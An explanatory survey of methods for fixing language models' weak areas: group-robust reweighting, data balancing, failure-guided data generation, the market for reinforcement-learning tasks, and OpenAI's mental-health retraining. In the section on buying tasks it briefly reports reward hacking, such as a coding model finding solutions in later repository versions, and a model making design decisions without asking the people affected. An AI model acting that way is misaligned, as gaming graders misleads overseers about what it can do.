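| Reference loss | 0.9 | 0.8 | 1.95 |
| Excess loss | 0.1 | 0.4 | 0.05 |
| Weight after | 0.30 | 0.41 | 0.29 |

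Group B now gains the most weight, because the reference model achieves a much lower loss there. Group C drops from the largest weight to the smallest.

Oren, Sagawa and colleagues (2019) proposed an early version of this correction in *Distributionally Robust Language Modeling*. They trained small language models on restaurant reviews and tested them on new reviews. Adding nine times as much news text to the training data raised the perplexity on reviews from 32 to 43, even though the number of training reviews stayed the same.

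To prevent this, they sorted the training sentences into ten topics by clustering and gave extra weight to the topics with the highest loss relative to a simple baseline model of each topic. This lowered the perplexity on reviews by 5.5 points, reversing about half of the increase caused by the news text. When they left out the baseline, the weight went almost entirely to news, which is harder to predict than reviews, and the model did worse on reviews.

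DoReMi, which Sang Michael Xie and colleagues published in 2023, applies the same idea to pre-training mixtures. It trains a small reference model on an ordinary mixture, then trains a second small model with group-robust weights based on how far its loss exceeds the reference model's. The full-size model then trains on a fixed mixture, set by averaging those weights over the second model's whole run. DoReMi is therefore another way to predict a mixture from small runs, and it doesn't adjust the weights if the full-size model has different weak areas.

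*Harnessing the Potential of Optimizing Data Mixtures via Bayesian Domain Reweighting* (Yuan, Lei and colleagues, 2026) found that DoReMi's weights swing widely during training, because a model that sees each text only once gives a noisy measure of its loss on each domain. DoReMi may therefore need to go through nearly all the training data before its average weights settle. The paper proposes a competing method and rates DoReMi's results as moderate. The swings are stronger evidence that DoReMi takes a lot of compute than that its final mixture is bad, since averaging removes much of the noise.

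A more serious problem for repairs is that the reference model can have the same weakness as the model being trained. Suppose group C is a rare language, and the reference model's loss of 1.95 is high only because it also saw very little of that language. A model with plenty of data might reach 1.3. The loss on group C could then fall by 0.7, more than on either of the other groups, but its excess loss is only 0.05, so the update reduces its weight even though more data could repair the weakness.

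A developer can avoid this by training a separate reference model for each group, using enough data from that group. AutoMixAlign, a 2025 method for preference training, uses one specialist model per data source. This approach takes more compute, and developers can't use it to estimate how well a model could do on a group for which nobody has enough data.

### Models that fit all their training data

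Reweighting can also fail because the model has nothing left to learn from its training examples. Sagawa and colleagues showed this with the bird photographs and two other tasks. In one, the model judged whether a person in a photograph has blond hair, and blond men were rare. In the other, it judged whether one sentence follows from another, and the rarest group was pairs where it does follow but there is a negation.

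With standard settings, the models classified at least 99% of the training examples in every group correctly, and did badly on the rare groups only when tested on new examples. If every group's training loss is close to zero, the multipliers e^(η × loss) are all close to 1 and the weights barely change. Changing them more would not help much, because a model that fits every training example has the lowest possible loss under any weights.

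The solution was to stop the model from fitting the training data perfectly. *Early stopping* ends training after a few passes. The table shows accuracy on new examples from the worst group, in per cent.

| Task | Ordinary, full training | Robust, full training | Ordinary, stopped early | Robust, stopped early |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Birds | 60.0 | 76.9 | 6.7 | 86.0 |
| Hair colour | 41.1 | 41.1 | 25.0 | 88.3 |
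| Sentence pairs | 65.7 | 66.4 | 66.0 | 77.7 |

When models were trained fully, robust training made almost no difference on two tasks, though it helped by 17 points on the bird task. Early stopping made ordinary training much worse on both image tasks, because a model that can't fit all the data fits the common groups first. Robust training and early stopping worked well only together. Robust training lowered average accuracy by 0.6 to 2.8 points compared with ordinary training stopped equally early.

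A penalty on large parameters is another form of *regularisation*, which covers techniques that limit how closely a model fits its training data. A strong penalty worked about as well as early stopping on the images but did not help on the sentence pairs.

Small groups may need still more weight than their training loss suggests. With a strong penalty, accuracy on the smallest bird group was 15.4 points lower on new images than on training images, compared with 1.0 point for the largest group. Sagawa and colleagues therefore added a correction to each group's loss before looking for the worst:

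adjusted loss = training loss + C/√n

where n is the number of training examples in the group and C is a constant that the developer tunes. With C = 2, the correction is 0.27 for a group of 56 examples and 0.06 for a group of 1,000. It raised worst-group accuracy on the birds from 84.6% to 90.5%, but lowered average accuracy from 96.6% to 93.7%.

This objection mostly doesn't apply to pre-training on abundant data, because the model sees each text only once. But when a developer repeats a rare domain many times, the loss on the training text can fall well below the loss on new text. A robust algorithm would then reduce the weight of the domain that the developer is trying to repair. Fine-tuning on a small dataset for several passes carries the same risk. A sensible precaution is to calculate the weights from held-out examples and keep those examples separate from the confirmation set.

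### Balancing the groups instead

A developer could instead train on every group equally often, without changing the weights. Sagawa and colleagues also tried this, choosing each method's settings by accuracy on held-out data.

| Task | Worst group: ordinary | Worst group: balanced | Worst group: robust | Average: ordinary | Average: balanced | Average: robust |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Birds | 63.7% | 88.0% | 91.4% | 97.0% | 95.1% | 93.5% |
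| Hair colour | 47.8% | 83.3% | 88.9% | 94.9% | 92.9% | 92.9% |
| Sentence pairs | 66.4% | 64.8% | 77.7% | 82.8% | 81.2% | 81.4% |

Balancing provided most of the benefit on the images. On the sentence pairs it did slightly worse than ordinary training, apparently because it emphasized the rare group too much at the expense of the others.

*Simple data balancing achieves competitive worst-group-accuracy* (Idrissi, Arjovsky and colleagues, 2021) makes a stronger case for balancing. It found that balancing matched the leading robust methods, while training faster and needing no extra settings. It also found that knowing the groups matters more for choosing between trained models than for training them. If that holds for language models, a developer with a limited labelling budget should label a test set by group before the training data.

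One way to balance groups is to discard data until they are all the same size. *Why does Throwing Away Data Improve Worst-Group Error?* (2022) proves that this lowers worst-group error for one simple kind of classifier when the data contains many extreme values. For pre-training, it would usually discard too much data. With domains of 900, 90 and 10 billion tokens, equal sizes would leave 30 billion tokens out of a trillion. Sampling the three domains equally for a trillion training tokens would use more of the data, but it would repeat the smallest domain about 33 times and still leave more than half of the largest unused.

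Balancing also assumes that the smallest groups are the weakest. A model may handle a small language well because it has learned a related one, and handle a large domain badly because the task is hard. Robust weights depend on each group's loss, not its size, so they can deal with both cases. For simple models, some fixed weights always give the same result as robust training. Sagawa and colleagues show that for neural networks such weights may not exist. In their example, robust training reaches a worst-group loss of 0.6, while every choice of fixed weights gives 1.0.

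These experiments used classifiers with only a few groups, so they don't settle which approach is better for language models. But they show that any test of a robust method should compare it with a balanced model, because balancing alone may be enough to beat ordinary training.

### Noisy data and unknown groups

A group can have a high loss because its text is garbled or its labels are wrong, and a robust algorithm will then give the most weight to the worst data. When Oren and colleagues weighted individual sentences instead of topics, perplexity on the reviews rose above 80, because the highest-loss sentences could be disfluent text unlike anything in the test set.

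Grouping by topic solved this problem because each topic contained many good sentences as well as bad ones. Subtracting a reference loss also helps, since a good reference model can't predict random errors either. It gives less protection against consistent errors, such as one source labelled by a different rule, because a reference model trained on that source can learn the rule. Oren and colleagues also kept each topic's weight between one tenth and five times its share of the data. The developer still has to read examples from any group whose weight stays high for a long time.

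The method also needs data that is divided into groups. Oren and colleagues inferred their groups by clustering, and Sagawa and colleagues report that robust training can still work when the groups are only roughly right. But a small weak area within a group, such as legal letters within Portuguese, may not show up in the group's loss.

### Prompt-GDRO and Rollout-GDRO

Another option is to use the model's own successes and failures to form groups during training. *Group Distributionally Robust Optimization-Driven Reinforcement Learning for LLM Reasoning* (Panaganti, Liang and colleagues, 2026) did this for mathematical problems.

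They started from *group relative policy optimisation* (GRPO), a common form of reinforcement learning. The model attempts each problem several times, in this case four, and a program marks each attempt right or wrong. The *advantage* of an attempt is

(its grade − the average grade for that problem) / the standard deviation of those grades

Training makes attempts with a positive advantage more likely and those with a negative advantage less likely. If all four attempts fail, every advantage is zero and the model learns almost nothing from the problem.

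The first method, Prompt-GDRO, sorts the problems into ten bins by recent pass@8, the share of rounds in which at least one of eight attempts is right. As the model improves, problems move to higher bins. For each bin, it keeps a running average S of the training loss and multiplies the advantages in that bin by e^(ηS), up to a limit. It uses the average loss per problem so that a bin does not gain weight just because it contains many problems.

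Weights proportional to e^(ηL) minimise a softened version of the worst-group loss:

soft maximum = (1/η) × log(e^(ηL₁) + e^(ηL₂) + … + e^(ηLₘ))

The soft maximum is never below the largest loss and exceeds it by at most log(m)/η. For losses of 1.0, 1.2 and 2.0, it is 2.60 with η = 1 and almost exactly 2.00 with η = 10. A larger η therefore brings it closer to the largest loss but makes the weights more sensitive to noise.

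Their second method, Rollout-GDRO, varies the number of attempts per problem between two and twelve while keeping the average at four. Noise is lowest when the number of attempts per problem in each bin is proportional to √v, where v is the variance of the training signal from one attempt. Suppose v is 1 for half the problems and 9 for the other half. The first half should then get two attempts per problem and the second half six. This lowers the average variance to 1.0, from 1.25 when every problem gets four attempts, with the same total number of attempts.

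Panaganti and colleagues trained three Qwen3 models on about 14,000 problems and tested them on six benchmarks. The table gives overall pass@8 and also the average accuracy of single attempts on AIME, a competition for strong secondary-school students.

| Model size | pass@8: GRPO | pass@8: Prompt-GDRO | pass@8: Rollout-GDRO | AIME: GRPO | AIME: Prompt-GDRO | AIME: Rollout-GDRO |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
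| 1.7 billion | 50.74% | 55.68% | 56.14% | 5.42% | 6.88% | 7.50% |
| 4 billion | 56.31% | 63.70% | 62.27% | 11.25% | 12.92% | 13.96% |
| 8 billion | 62.04% | 67.60% | 67.75% | 14.38% | 16.04% | 15.63% |

Prompt-GDRO improves overall performance by 9.7%, 13.1% and 9.0% in relative terms, or 4.9 to 7.4 percentage points. These figures don't measure worst-group performance. The scores come from the best checkpoint of each run, which probably makes them somewhat too high.

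Treating each benchmark as a group gives a rough check on the worst case, and by this measure Prompt-GDRO improved the average much more than the worst group. AIME was the lowest-scoring benchmark for every model, and Prompt-GDRO raised scores on it by only about 1.5 points. Over eight attempts at each of the 60 problems from two years of the competition, that is seven or eight more correct answers out of 480. The smallest model improved by almost 13 points on MATH 500, where it already scored highest.

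Panaganti and colleagues report worst-group accuracy only in what they call a toy study, on the MATH benchmark. Accuracy on the worst group was 33.9% with GRPO, 37.7% with an existing group-robust method and 39.6% with Prompt-GDRO. The gain is worthwhile, but it comes from a single small study.

The method probably does less for the hardest problems because, when the model always fails a problem, the advantages are all zero and the problem adds almost nothing to the training loss. The same is true of problems the model always solves. During training, the weight shifted towards bins with a pass@8 of 60% to 90%, which Panaganti and colleagues call the learning frontier. Concentrating on these problems is a reasonable way to raise the average, but it is not the same as training on the worst group. At the end of the smallest model's training, about 45% of the problems were still in the lowest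 bin, with a pass@8 below 10%.

More attempts could help there in a way that larger weights can't, because a weight has no effect if every attempt fails. If the model solves a problem 5% of the time, four attempts have a 19% chance of including a success, and twelve have a 46% chance. But Rollout-GDRO also favoured the higher bins, at least for the largest model. The paper states that at one point over 80% of the 4-billion-parameter model's attempts went to less than 20% of the problems. With an average of four attempts per problem and a maximum of twelve, the share can't have been more than 60%.

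Bins based on difficulty need no labels, but they don't correspond to weak areas a developer could describe. The lowest bin may contain geometry, number theory and problems whose answer key is wrong. Its score also stays low however much the model improves, because problems leave the bin once the model starts to solve them. A developer using this method still needs fixed groups, such as topics, to judge whether a repair has worked.

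### DUCB-OGD and a worst group that keeps changing

When the groups are fixed, the worst one may change during training, and the algorithm's information about the others becomes outdated. *Dynamic Minimax Regret Optimization for Robust LLM Post-Training* (Zang, Dong and colleagues, 2026) measured how often this happens with two to four data sources.

| Type of training | Changes of worst source per 1,000 steps | Range across experiments |
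|---|---|---|
| Supervised fine-tuning | 41 | 3 to 124 |
| Preference training (DPO) | 31 | 13 to 53 |
| Reinforcement learning | 20 | 0 to 32 |

Some of these changes are probably noise, because two sources with nearly equal losses will often swap places. Others are lasting. In one experiment, the model at first did worse on Countdown (an arithmetic game) than on ARC (a set of visual puzzles), but the order later reversed.

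Zang and colleagues' method, DUCB-OGD, uses only the losses that training already produces. It keeps a recent average loss for each source and samples next from the source with the highest

recent average loss + c/√N

N is the number of recent observations of the source. It shrinks a little at each step when the algorithm does not sample that source, so old information gradually counts for less. If c is 1, a source with an average loss of 1.5 and 100 recent observations has a priority of 1.6, while one with an average loss of 1.4 and only four has a priority of 1.9. The algorithm samples the second source because its loss may have risen since the last check. In practice, Zang and colleagues add some randomness so that each batch can contain several sources.

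They prove that the gap between the worst source's loss and the best achievable worst-case loss, averaged over training, shrinks roughly in proportion to (K/T)^(1/4) for K sources and T steps. Halving the gap therefore takes up to 16 times as many steps. Re-testing the current model on all its earlier data would reduce this to four times, but would require much more computation. The proof assumes a simpler kind of loss than a language model's, so it does not guarantee the same result for language models.

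The experiments compared DUCB-OGD with equal sampling from all sources on models with 0.5 to 9 billion parameters. The table shows final accuracy in per cent.

| Training and model | Worst source: equal | Worst source: DUCB-OGD | Average: equal | Average: DUCB-OGD |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Supervised, Qwen2.5-3B | 22.85 | 24.02 | 29.79 | 26.95 |
| Supervised, Qwen2.5-7B | 27.15 | 28.52 | 39.36 | 37.89 |
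| Supervised, Llama3.1-8B | 22.07 | 24.22 | 25.98 | 25.29 |
| Preference, Qwen2.5-3B | 76.76 | 79.33 | 80.53 | 81.59 |
| Preference, Llama3.2-3B | 73.79 | 77.42 | 81.06 | 81.88 |
| Reasoning, Qwen2.5-0.5B | 14.73 | 16.53 | 23.01 | 22.88 |
| Reasoning, Qwen2.5-1.5B | 18.89 | 21.81 | 28.98 | 28.74 |
| Reasoning, Llama3.2-1B | 10.79 | 15.40 | 21.87 | 25.07 |
| Common sense, Qwen3-8B | 81.40 | 81.40 | 83.50 | 87.20 |
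| Common sense, Qwen2.5-3B | 65.38 | 69.77 | 72.27 | 75.39 |
| Common sense, Llama3.2-3B | 69.23 | 74.41 | 73.44 | 75.78 |
| Common sense, GLM4-9B | 77.91 | 84.88 | 84.08 | 87.74 |

The reasoning and common-sense rows show results from reinforcement learning. Accuracy on the worst source rose in eleven of the twelve comparisons and stayed the same in the other. This is better evidence of a worst-case improvement than the Prompt-GDRO study provides. Average accuracy rose in seven comparisons and fell in five, including all three that used supervised fine-tuning.

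The trade-off was poor in supervised fine-tuning, where there were only two tests, one of mathematics and one of following instructions. The lower score rose by 1.2 to 2.2 points, while the higher one, calculated from the lower score and the average, fell by 3.5 to 6.9 points. The gains are also small enough to be noise. The lower scores all match whole numbers of correct answers out of 512, which would make the gains 6, 7 and 11 questions.

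The preference result for Qwen2.5-3B is the most reliable, because Zang and colleagues repeated it with three seeds. DUCB-OGD did better in every pair of runs, by an average of 2.6 points. The largest gain, 7 points for GLM4-9B, may amount to only six more correct answers, because both of that model's worst-source scores are consistent with a group of 86 questions.

The gains may not come from following every change in which source is worst. The gains were smallest in supervised fine-tuning, where the worst source changed most often. The tasks differ in many other ways, but a method that adjusts the weights more slowly might do nearly as well.

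The preference experiments also tested methods based on excess loss. The better version of AutoMixAlign, which uses specialist models, reached 80.25% on the worst source for Qwen2.5-3B, slightly above DUCB-OGD, and tied with it on Llama3.2-3B. A version that needs less compute estimated the reference losses from a short initial run. It beat equal sampling on Qwen but reached only 71.37% on Llama, 2.4 points below equal sampling, which suggests that a poor reference model can be worse than none.

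Zang and colleagues also tried fixed weights based on the estimated reference losses. On Llama3.2-3B, these gave the best worst-source accuracy of any method, 80.24% compared with 77.42% for DUCB-OGD, and almost the same average accuracy. The paper's main comparison doesn't include this result. On Qwen2.5-3B, fixed weights set this way gave the lowest worst-source accuracy, 75.00%. DUCB-OGD added only 0.04 seconds to a 22-second training step, so a developer can easily compare it with equal sampling and one or two fixed mixtures, and choose the one with the best worst-group accuracy on held-out data.

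## Collecting and generating new data from observed failures

Reweighting and oversampling work only with examples the developer already has. If a weak area has too few good examples, the developer has to collect or write more, using the observed failures as a guide. The usual procedure has seven steps.

1. Choose a failing cluster, and set aside separate questions from the same area as a confirmation set.
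2. Get correct answers to the failed questions from a source better than the model, such as an expert, a stronger model or a program.
3. Write varied new cases around each failure, again with correct answers.
4. Remove near-duplicates and anything that matches a test question.
5. Mix the new cases with ordinary training data.
6. Retrain the model.
7. Score the old and new models on the confirmation set.

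The fourth step is easy to do badly. If a new case paraphrases a question in the confirmation set, the retrained model may have memorised the answer, which would raise its score without repairing the weakness. A search for identical wording won't find paraphrases, so someone has to compare the meanings, usually with the help of a language model.

### Why raw logs teach the model its own mistakes

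The cheapest source of text about a weak area is the log of the model's own conversations, but the answers in it are the ones the model already gives. If the model gives answer y with probability p(y), that answer makes up about a share p(y) of the log. The average push from a small step of supervised fine-tuning on the log is

sum over all y of p(y) × (change in log p(y)) = change in (sum of all p(y)) = 0

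When a model trains on all of its own logged answers, the changes in their probabilities cancel out on average, because the probabilities must add up to one. A model that gets 40% of a cluster of questions right will still get about 40% right. In practice, a log is finite and training may go through it several times, which strengthens whatever answers it contains, including the wrong ones. A log of failures alone is worse, because every answer in it is wrong. Keeping only the correct answers helps, but it leaves nothing to learn from on questions the model always fails.

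Wrong answers can be useful if the training treats them as wrong. *APT* (Rao, Lin and colleagues, 2025) used the model's failed answer as the worse response in preference training and the reference answer as the better one. A separate grading model identified the failures. For each set of failures, the method also retrieved an equal number of similar questions from a large pool of existing instruction data, so that the model would not overfit to a few mistakes. The loss combined DPO with supervised fine-tuning on the better answers, and the whole process ran for several rounds.

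The table compares percentage scores before and after this training. The starting models had already trained on data from all three domains, and each column shows a version targeted at that column's domain.

| Model | Mathematics | Coding | Following instructions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 2 7B, before | 34.1 | 25.0 | 19.1 |
| Llama 2 7B, after | 39.2 | 28.4 | 25.0 |
| Mistral 7B, before | 58.2 | 43.7 | 30.0 |
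| Mistral 7B, after | 61.8 | 49.7 | 35.0 |

Training on the wrong answers helped a lot in two of the three domains. When Rao and colleagues trained Llama on the same questions with supervised fine-tuning alone, it scored 32.6% in mathematics and 18.0% on instructions, both lower than before training. After one round of preference training, it scored 38.1% and 23.7%. In coding, the two methods scored nearly the same, at 28.1% and 28.2%.

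The outside grader mattered too. When Llama graded its own answers, it reached only 34.8% in mathematics and fell slightly on instructions, to 18.7%.

These scores cover whole domains. For the failing cases, Rao and colleagues report considerably fewer low-graded answers, but they counted these on the training questions, whose correct answers the model had just seen. The result doesn't show whether the model would do better on new questions of the same kind.

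### Four kinds of case to write around a failure

A language model can generate more data from a failure by rewriting the failed question. Yuan and Qian (2026), in *Failure-Guided Co-Evolution of Prompts and Training Data*, warn that this tends to produce near-copies, which change the wording but keep the same names, structure and reasoning. These copies repeat a situation the data already covers.

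The Forge system first describes an agent's mistake in general terms. In one test, an agent had to follow every classical artist on Spotify with at least 16 followers, but missed one because it read only the first page of results. In another, it accepted only two of ten payment requests on Venmo for the same reason. Forge labeled both mistakes "incomplete paginated search", a description that can then guide the creation of new tasks in any app.

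It then writes four kinds of cases. New instances need the same correction in a different setting. Negative cases look similar, but the correction must not be applied. Boundary cases change the one condition that determines the right answer. Stress cases add distractors. An agent that practised only on new instances of the paging mistake might learn to read every page even when the user wants only the latest message.

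Yuan and Qian work through a failure from HotPotQA, a test of questions that require combining facts from several articles. The question asked which actor played Marty McFly in *Back to the Future* and co-hosted a particular Emmy ceremony. The model answered "Michael J. Fox", but the answer key had "Michael Andrew Fox". Forge recorded the mistake as giving the wrong form of a name and generated these cases, shortened here:

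| Kind of case | What the new question asks for | Correct answer |
|---|---|---|
| New instance | The *Men in Black* actor behind Agent J, by full biographical name | Willard Carroll Smith II |
| Correction must not apply | The professional name of an Oscars host born Caryn Elaine Johnson | Whoopi Goldberg |
| Boundary | The professional name of the same Emmy host as in the original question | Michael J. Fox |
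| Distractors | The exact full name of the writer of "Manic Monday", with articles about other people called Prince | Prince Rogers Nelson |

The four cases together teach the sensible rule of giving the kind of name a question asks for. But the original question, as Yuan and Qian describe it, did not ask for a full name, and most people would accept "Michael J. Fox", so the failure looks more like a fault in the answer key than a weakness in the model. A model that learned the rule perfectly could still fail the original question, and a developer who checked the key first would probably have discarded this failure.

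Before Forge accepts a new case, a second agent checks that the answer is correct and that the case matches the intended mistake and kind. On four benchmarks, Forge accepted 234 of 270 attempts. Another 25 failed the checks, and 11 produced unusable output. GPT-5.5 ran both the writer and the checker, so the checker may miss the writer's errors, and Yuan and Qian did not have people audit the answers. They used GPT-5.5 to look for test questions in all the new cases and had people check a random tenth, and found none.

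Forge changes only the model's prompts, not its weights. It uses the new cases as practice questions in a search that repeatedly rewrites those prompts. Its main result, a rise in the average score on eight benchmarks from 55.7% to 72.2%, is therefore not evidence about retraining.

In a separate experiment that did update the weights, Yuan and Qian trained Qwen3.5-35B-A3B with GRPO for 100 steps, either on the original examples or on those plus 80 to 93 new cases from Forge. Accuracy rose from 57% to 65% on HotPotQA, from 69% to 73% on labelling financial figures and from 43% to 51% on predicting criminal charges.

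Each test had only 100 questions, so the standard error of each gain is about 7 points if the two scores are independent. The 20 extra correct answers out of 300 are encouraging, but they come from one run per condition. The comparison also had no control using cases generated from randomly chosen examples, although such cases lowered the average score by 1.8 points in the prompt search. Yuan and Qian did not report whether the specific mistakes used to generate the new cases became less common after retraining.

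### Generating new problems from the concepts in old ones

A weakness as broad as geometry may need more than a few dozen new cases. In *SwS*, Liang, Li and colleagues (2025) automated most of the procedure for mathematics and generated 40,000 new problems per model.

The method starts with a short run of reinforcement learning on problems with known answers, because a model quickly learns to solve many of the problems it fails at first. During this run, it records the model's accuracy on each problem in every pass. A problem counts as a weakness if

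highest accuracy in any pass < 50%, and the trend in accuracy is downward

Taken literally, this rule leaves out problems that the model never solves, because an accuracy that stays at zero has a flat trend.

A language model, Llama 3.3 70B, then lists the concepts involved in each failed problem, such as the distance formula in three dimensions. The method combines concepts from the same category that often occur together, and Llama writes a new problem for each combination. Categories with more failures get more of the new problems:

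problems for a category = total × its failure rate / sum of all the failure rates

If three categories have failure rates of 20%, 10% and 10%, the first gets half of the problems.

Most of the generated problems are unusable, and in the largest experiment the quality check alone rejected 78% of the problems that reached it. A stronger reasoning model then answers each remaining problem several times, and the method drops the problem unless at least half of the answers agree. Finally, the method keeps only problems that the model being trained solves 25% to 75% of the time, since GRPO provides no training signal when every attempt at a problem gets the same grade.

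The control models trained for the same number of steps on only the original problems. For a 7-billion-parameter model, average accuracy on eight benchmarks was 56.7% with the new problems and 46.7% without them. For a 32-billion-parameter model, it was 68.4% with them and 60.7% without. A 3-billion-parameter model gained only 2.5 points.

The two larger gains are partly due to luck. The averages include single attempts at two AIME competitions, and on one of them the largest model's score rose from 6.7% to 40.0%. Over 32 attempts, it rose from 24.6% to 31.8%. Using the 32-attempt scores for both competitions reduces the average gains to 8.3 and 4.3 points. The control rules out extra training as the explanation, but not the possibility that 40,000 new problems on any topic would have worked as well.

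Liang and colleagues tested their 7-billion-parameter model on the problems it had consistently failed. After training with the new data, it solved more of them than the control did, with the largest differences in its three weakest areas: 20% in intermediate algebra and 5% each in geometry and precalculus. Both models had trained on these problems, so this was not a held-out test. But the model with the new data had trained on each one only about a quarter as often as the control, so memorisation is unlikely to explain its advantage.

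A side experiment provides a better test of the failing groups, in a setting where no stronger model exists to supply answers. The researchers used a teacher that was weaker than the student overall but better in some areas. The teacher answered only 80.6% of 500 test problems correctly. The researchers then kept only the problems on which most of the teacher's answers agreed and the student gave that same answer at least a quarter of the time. This left 407 problems, with 97.5% of the labels correct. The student rarely makes the same mistake as the teacher, so the filter catches most wrong labels, but it also discards the problems that are hardest for the student.

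After the student trained on data labelled this way, its accuracy on new problems in its worst category, intermediate algebra, rose from 58.7% to 64.4%. The simple average over seven categories rose by about the same amount, 6.1 points. Accuracy on geometry barely rose, from 66.8% to 67.5%. This experiment has no reported control with the same amount of extra training, so some of these gains may come simply from training more.

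The method worked less well when the student, a 14-billion-parameter model, wrote, checked and answered its own problems. Its average rose by only 1.2 points, and its 32-attempt scores on both AIME competitions fell. The student rated its own problems too generously, and after the preliminary training it already solved nearly half of them on every attempt. A developer therefore needs some source that is better than the model, at least within the weak area.

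### From seen failures to unseen ones

All these methods start from observed failures. Lippmann, Spaan and Yang (2025) tried to go beyond observed failures in *Illuminating Blind Spots of Language Models with Targeted Agent-in-the-Loop Synthetic Data*. They studied *confident errors*, which are wrong answers that a model assigns a probability of at least 65%.

The models BERT and Llama 2 7B classified film reviews as positive or negative, and judged whether two sentences mean the same thing and whether a passage answers a question. Automatic attacks exposed more errors by changing words or letters while keeping the meaning. In one example, replacing "sad" with "dejected" made a model confidently label an unhappy message as positive.

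A person or GPT-3.5 Turbo then wrote two kinds of explanation. An *abstraction* describes what the failure has in common with similar ones, such as trouble with less common words for sadness. An *extrapolation* is a different possible cause that nobody has yet observed. The person or model wrote new labelled examples to fit each explanation, and these added 2% to the training data. The comparison model trained on the same number of observed failures, with the labels corrected.

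On average across the models, tasks and attacks, training on the language model's examples reduced confident errors on new test examples by 23.4%, compared with 21.7% for the human-written examples and about 8% for the relabelled failures. Accuracy on unaltered text stayed within about a percentage point of the original. Training on varied, newly written cases was clearly more effective than training on the failures themselves, though the study does not separate the effects of abstraction and extrapolation.

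Individual results varied widely around the averages. On the sentence-pair task, human examples cut BERT's confident errors under one attack from 952 to 418, while GPT-3.5's examples cut them only to 851. On the question task, human examples raised BERT's confident errors by 5.5% under the same attack. Several participants had not understood the task. Hiring 168 people cost $1,072, while an equivalent amount of data from GPT-3.5 cost $46.

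Lippmann and colleagues counted all confident errors together, so the main results don't show which weak areas shrank or whether any unseen weak areas did. The count can also fall because a model becomes less sure of a wrong answer without correcting it. They found that the models' confidence in wrong answers generally fell, which is useful if a system passes uncertain cases to a person. But they measured accuracy only on unaltered text, so it is unclear how many of the attacked examples the models learned to answer correctly.

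The right amount of new data is also uncertain. It made up about 2% of the training set in this study, 31% to 44% in the Forge retraining test and 77% in the smaller SwS experiments. Adding more can lower performance. When Rao and colleagues doubled the number of similar questions retrieved for each set of failures, Llama's score on instructions fell from 23.7% to 21.3%.

### Buying tasks that current models fail

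Large AI companies buy much of this kind of data from specialist firms, mainly as environments and tasks for reinforcement learning. An *environment* consists of a simulated setting, such as a code repository or a copy of a shopping site, and the actions a model can take in it. A *task* adds an instruction and a grader. Developers also use successful attempts at these tasks as examples for supervised fine-tuning.

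Barber and Denain described this market for the research organisation Epoch AI, based on interviews with 18 people at AI companies and their suppliers. Most tasks cost $200 to $2,000, but an especially complex one can cost $20,000. A copy of a simple website costs about $20,000, and one interviewee estimated that a good copy of a product like Slack costs around $300,000. Contracts often run to six or seven figures per quarter, and exclusive rights cost four to five times as much. The interviewees were few and had a commercial interest in the subject, but several agreed on the usual price of a task.

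The market has kept growing. Mercor, which used to sell mainly human-labelled data, now sells environments too. Its acquisitions include Deeptune, as Riley reported in July (*Mercor buys Deeptune to build training environments for AI agents*, 2026).

Buyers want tasks that current models usually fail but sometimes solve. Several interviewees mentioned a minimum success rate of 2% to 3%, or one success in 64 or 128 attempts. A model with a 2% success rate on a task has a 15% chance of solving it at least once in eight attempts, a 73% chance in 64 and a 92% chance in 128. The number of attempts a company can run on each task therefore limits how hard its tasks can be. Some tasks that the model never solves are worth keeping, because they may become learnable later in training, but a person should solve them first to show they are possible. One interviewee suggested dropping a task once the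 model solves it about 70% of the time.

The interviewees' main worry was *reward hacking*, in which a model gets a high grade without doing the task. For example, a coding model might look up the solution in later versions of the same repository. Training would then reward the shortcut without fixing the weakness.

Mechanize, a supplier with about 35 staff, describes on a page for job applicants how it builds software tasks. One engineer spends about a week on each task, mostly checking the grader. The task must capture "a real lack of an important capability" in frontier models, and comes with an explanation, based on many recorded attempts, of why the models fail.

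A good task might reveal that a model ignores a project's coding conventions or makes an important design decision without asking the people affected. In a bad task, the grader might require a parameter name that the model could not have known. In another bad task, the model was told to push its work to the main branch. It pushed to the main branch of its own copy and got zero because the grader checked only the original. The failures on these bad tasks come from missing information and a broken test, so training on them would teach the model nothing useful.

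This is Mechanize's account of its own standards, and neither Mechanize nor Barber and Denain report how much models improve after training on such tasks. Which weak areas get attention also depends on the market. One supplier told Barber and Denain that AI companies concentrate on what is valuable and measurable, and expected rapid growth in office tasks such as updating customer records. Suppliers are less likely to cover a rare language whose speakers spend little on AI, or a skill that is hard to grade.

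### Retraining ChatGPT for rare mental-health conversations

On October 3, 2025, OpenAI updated ChatGPT's default model to respond better to people in distress. The work began with written guides to good and bad responses in each type of conversation. More than 170 clinicians helped by writing ideal responses, rating the model's answers or advising on the approach. OpenAI then retrained the model and reported the results in *Strengthening ChatGPT's responses in sensitive conversations* (2025).

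| | Psychosis, mania and similar | Suicide and self-harm | Emotional reliance on AI |
|---|---|---|---|
| Share of weekly users showing possible signs | 0.07% | 0.15% | 0.15% |
| Acceptable responses on difficult tests, August model | 27% | 77% | 50% |
| Acceptable responses on difficult tests, October model | 92% | 91% | 97% |
| Estimated fall in unacceptable responses in real use | 65% | 65% | 80% |
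| Fall in undesired responses compared with GPT-4o, rated by clinicians | 39% | 52% | 42% |

All three measures improved substantially. At these rates, an average over all conversations would have hidden the improvement, as it hid the problem. But the design leaves several questions open.

The difficult tests probably exaggerate the gains. OpenAI built them around cases where its existing models were not yet giving ideal responses, according to its *Addendum to GPT-5 System Card* (2025). Some of those failures would have disappeared with any new model, just as people picked for low scores tend to do better on a retest. On two older self-harm tests, the share of acceptable responses rose by only 6 points (from 87.4% to 93.3%) and 8.5 points (from 80.5% to 89.0%). Scores rose about as much in some categories the update did not target, including an 8-point gain on requests about non-violent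 crime, so the update may have made the model more careful in general. The much larger gains on the difficult tests suggest a targeted effect too, but without a random control, nobody can say how large it was.

The estimated falls of 65% and 80% in real use may reflect other changes as well as the retraining. OpenAI also added crisis hotlines and reminders to take breaks, and redirected some sensitive conversations to safer models.

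Rare conversations are also hard to count. Signs of psychosis or mania appear in about 0.01% of messages. Suppose a detector catches 99% of these and wrongly flags one ordinary message in a thousand. In a million messages, it would find 99 of the 100 real cases and flag about 1,000 ordinary messages. A small change in the detector could alter the estimates considerably, and OpenAI warns that its figures may change as its methods improve.

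The clinicians provide a check separate from the company's automatic graders, but they compared the October model with GPT-4o, an older model that differs in many other ways. They agreed with one another on 71% to 77% of ratings. All the measures concern whether a response was acceptable, not whether users were better off afterwards.

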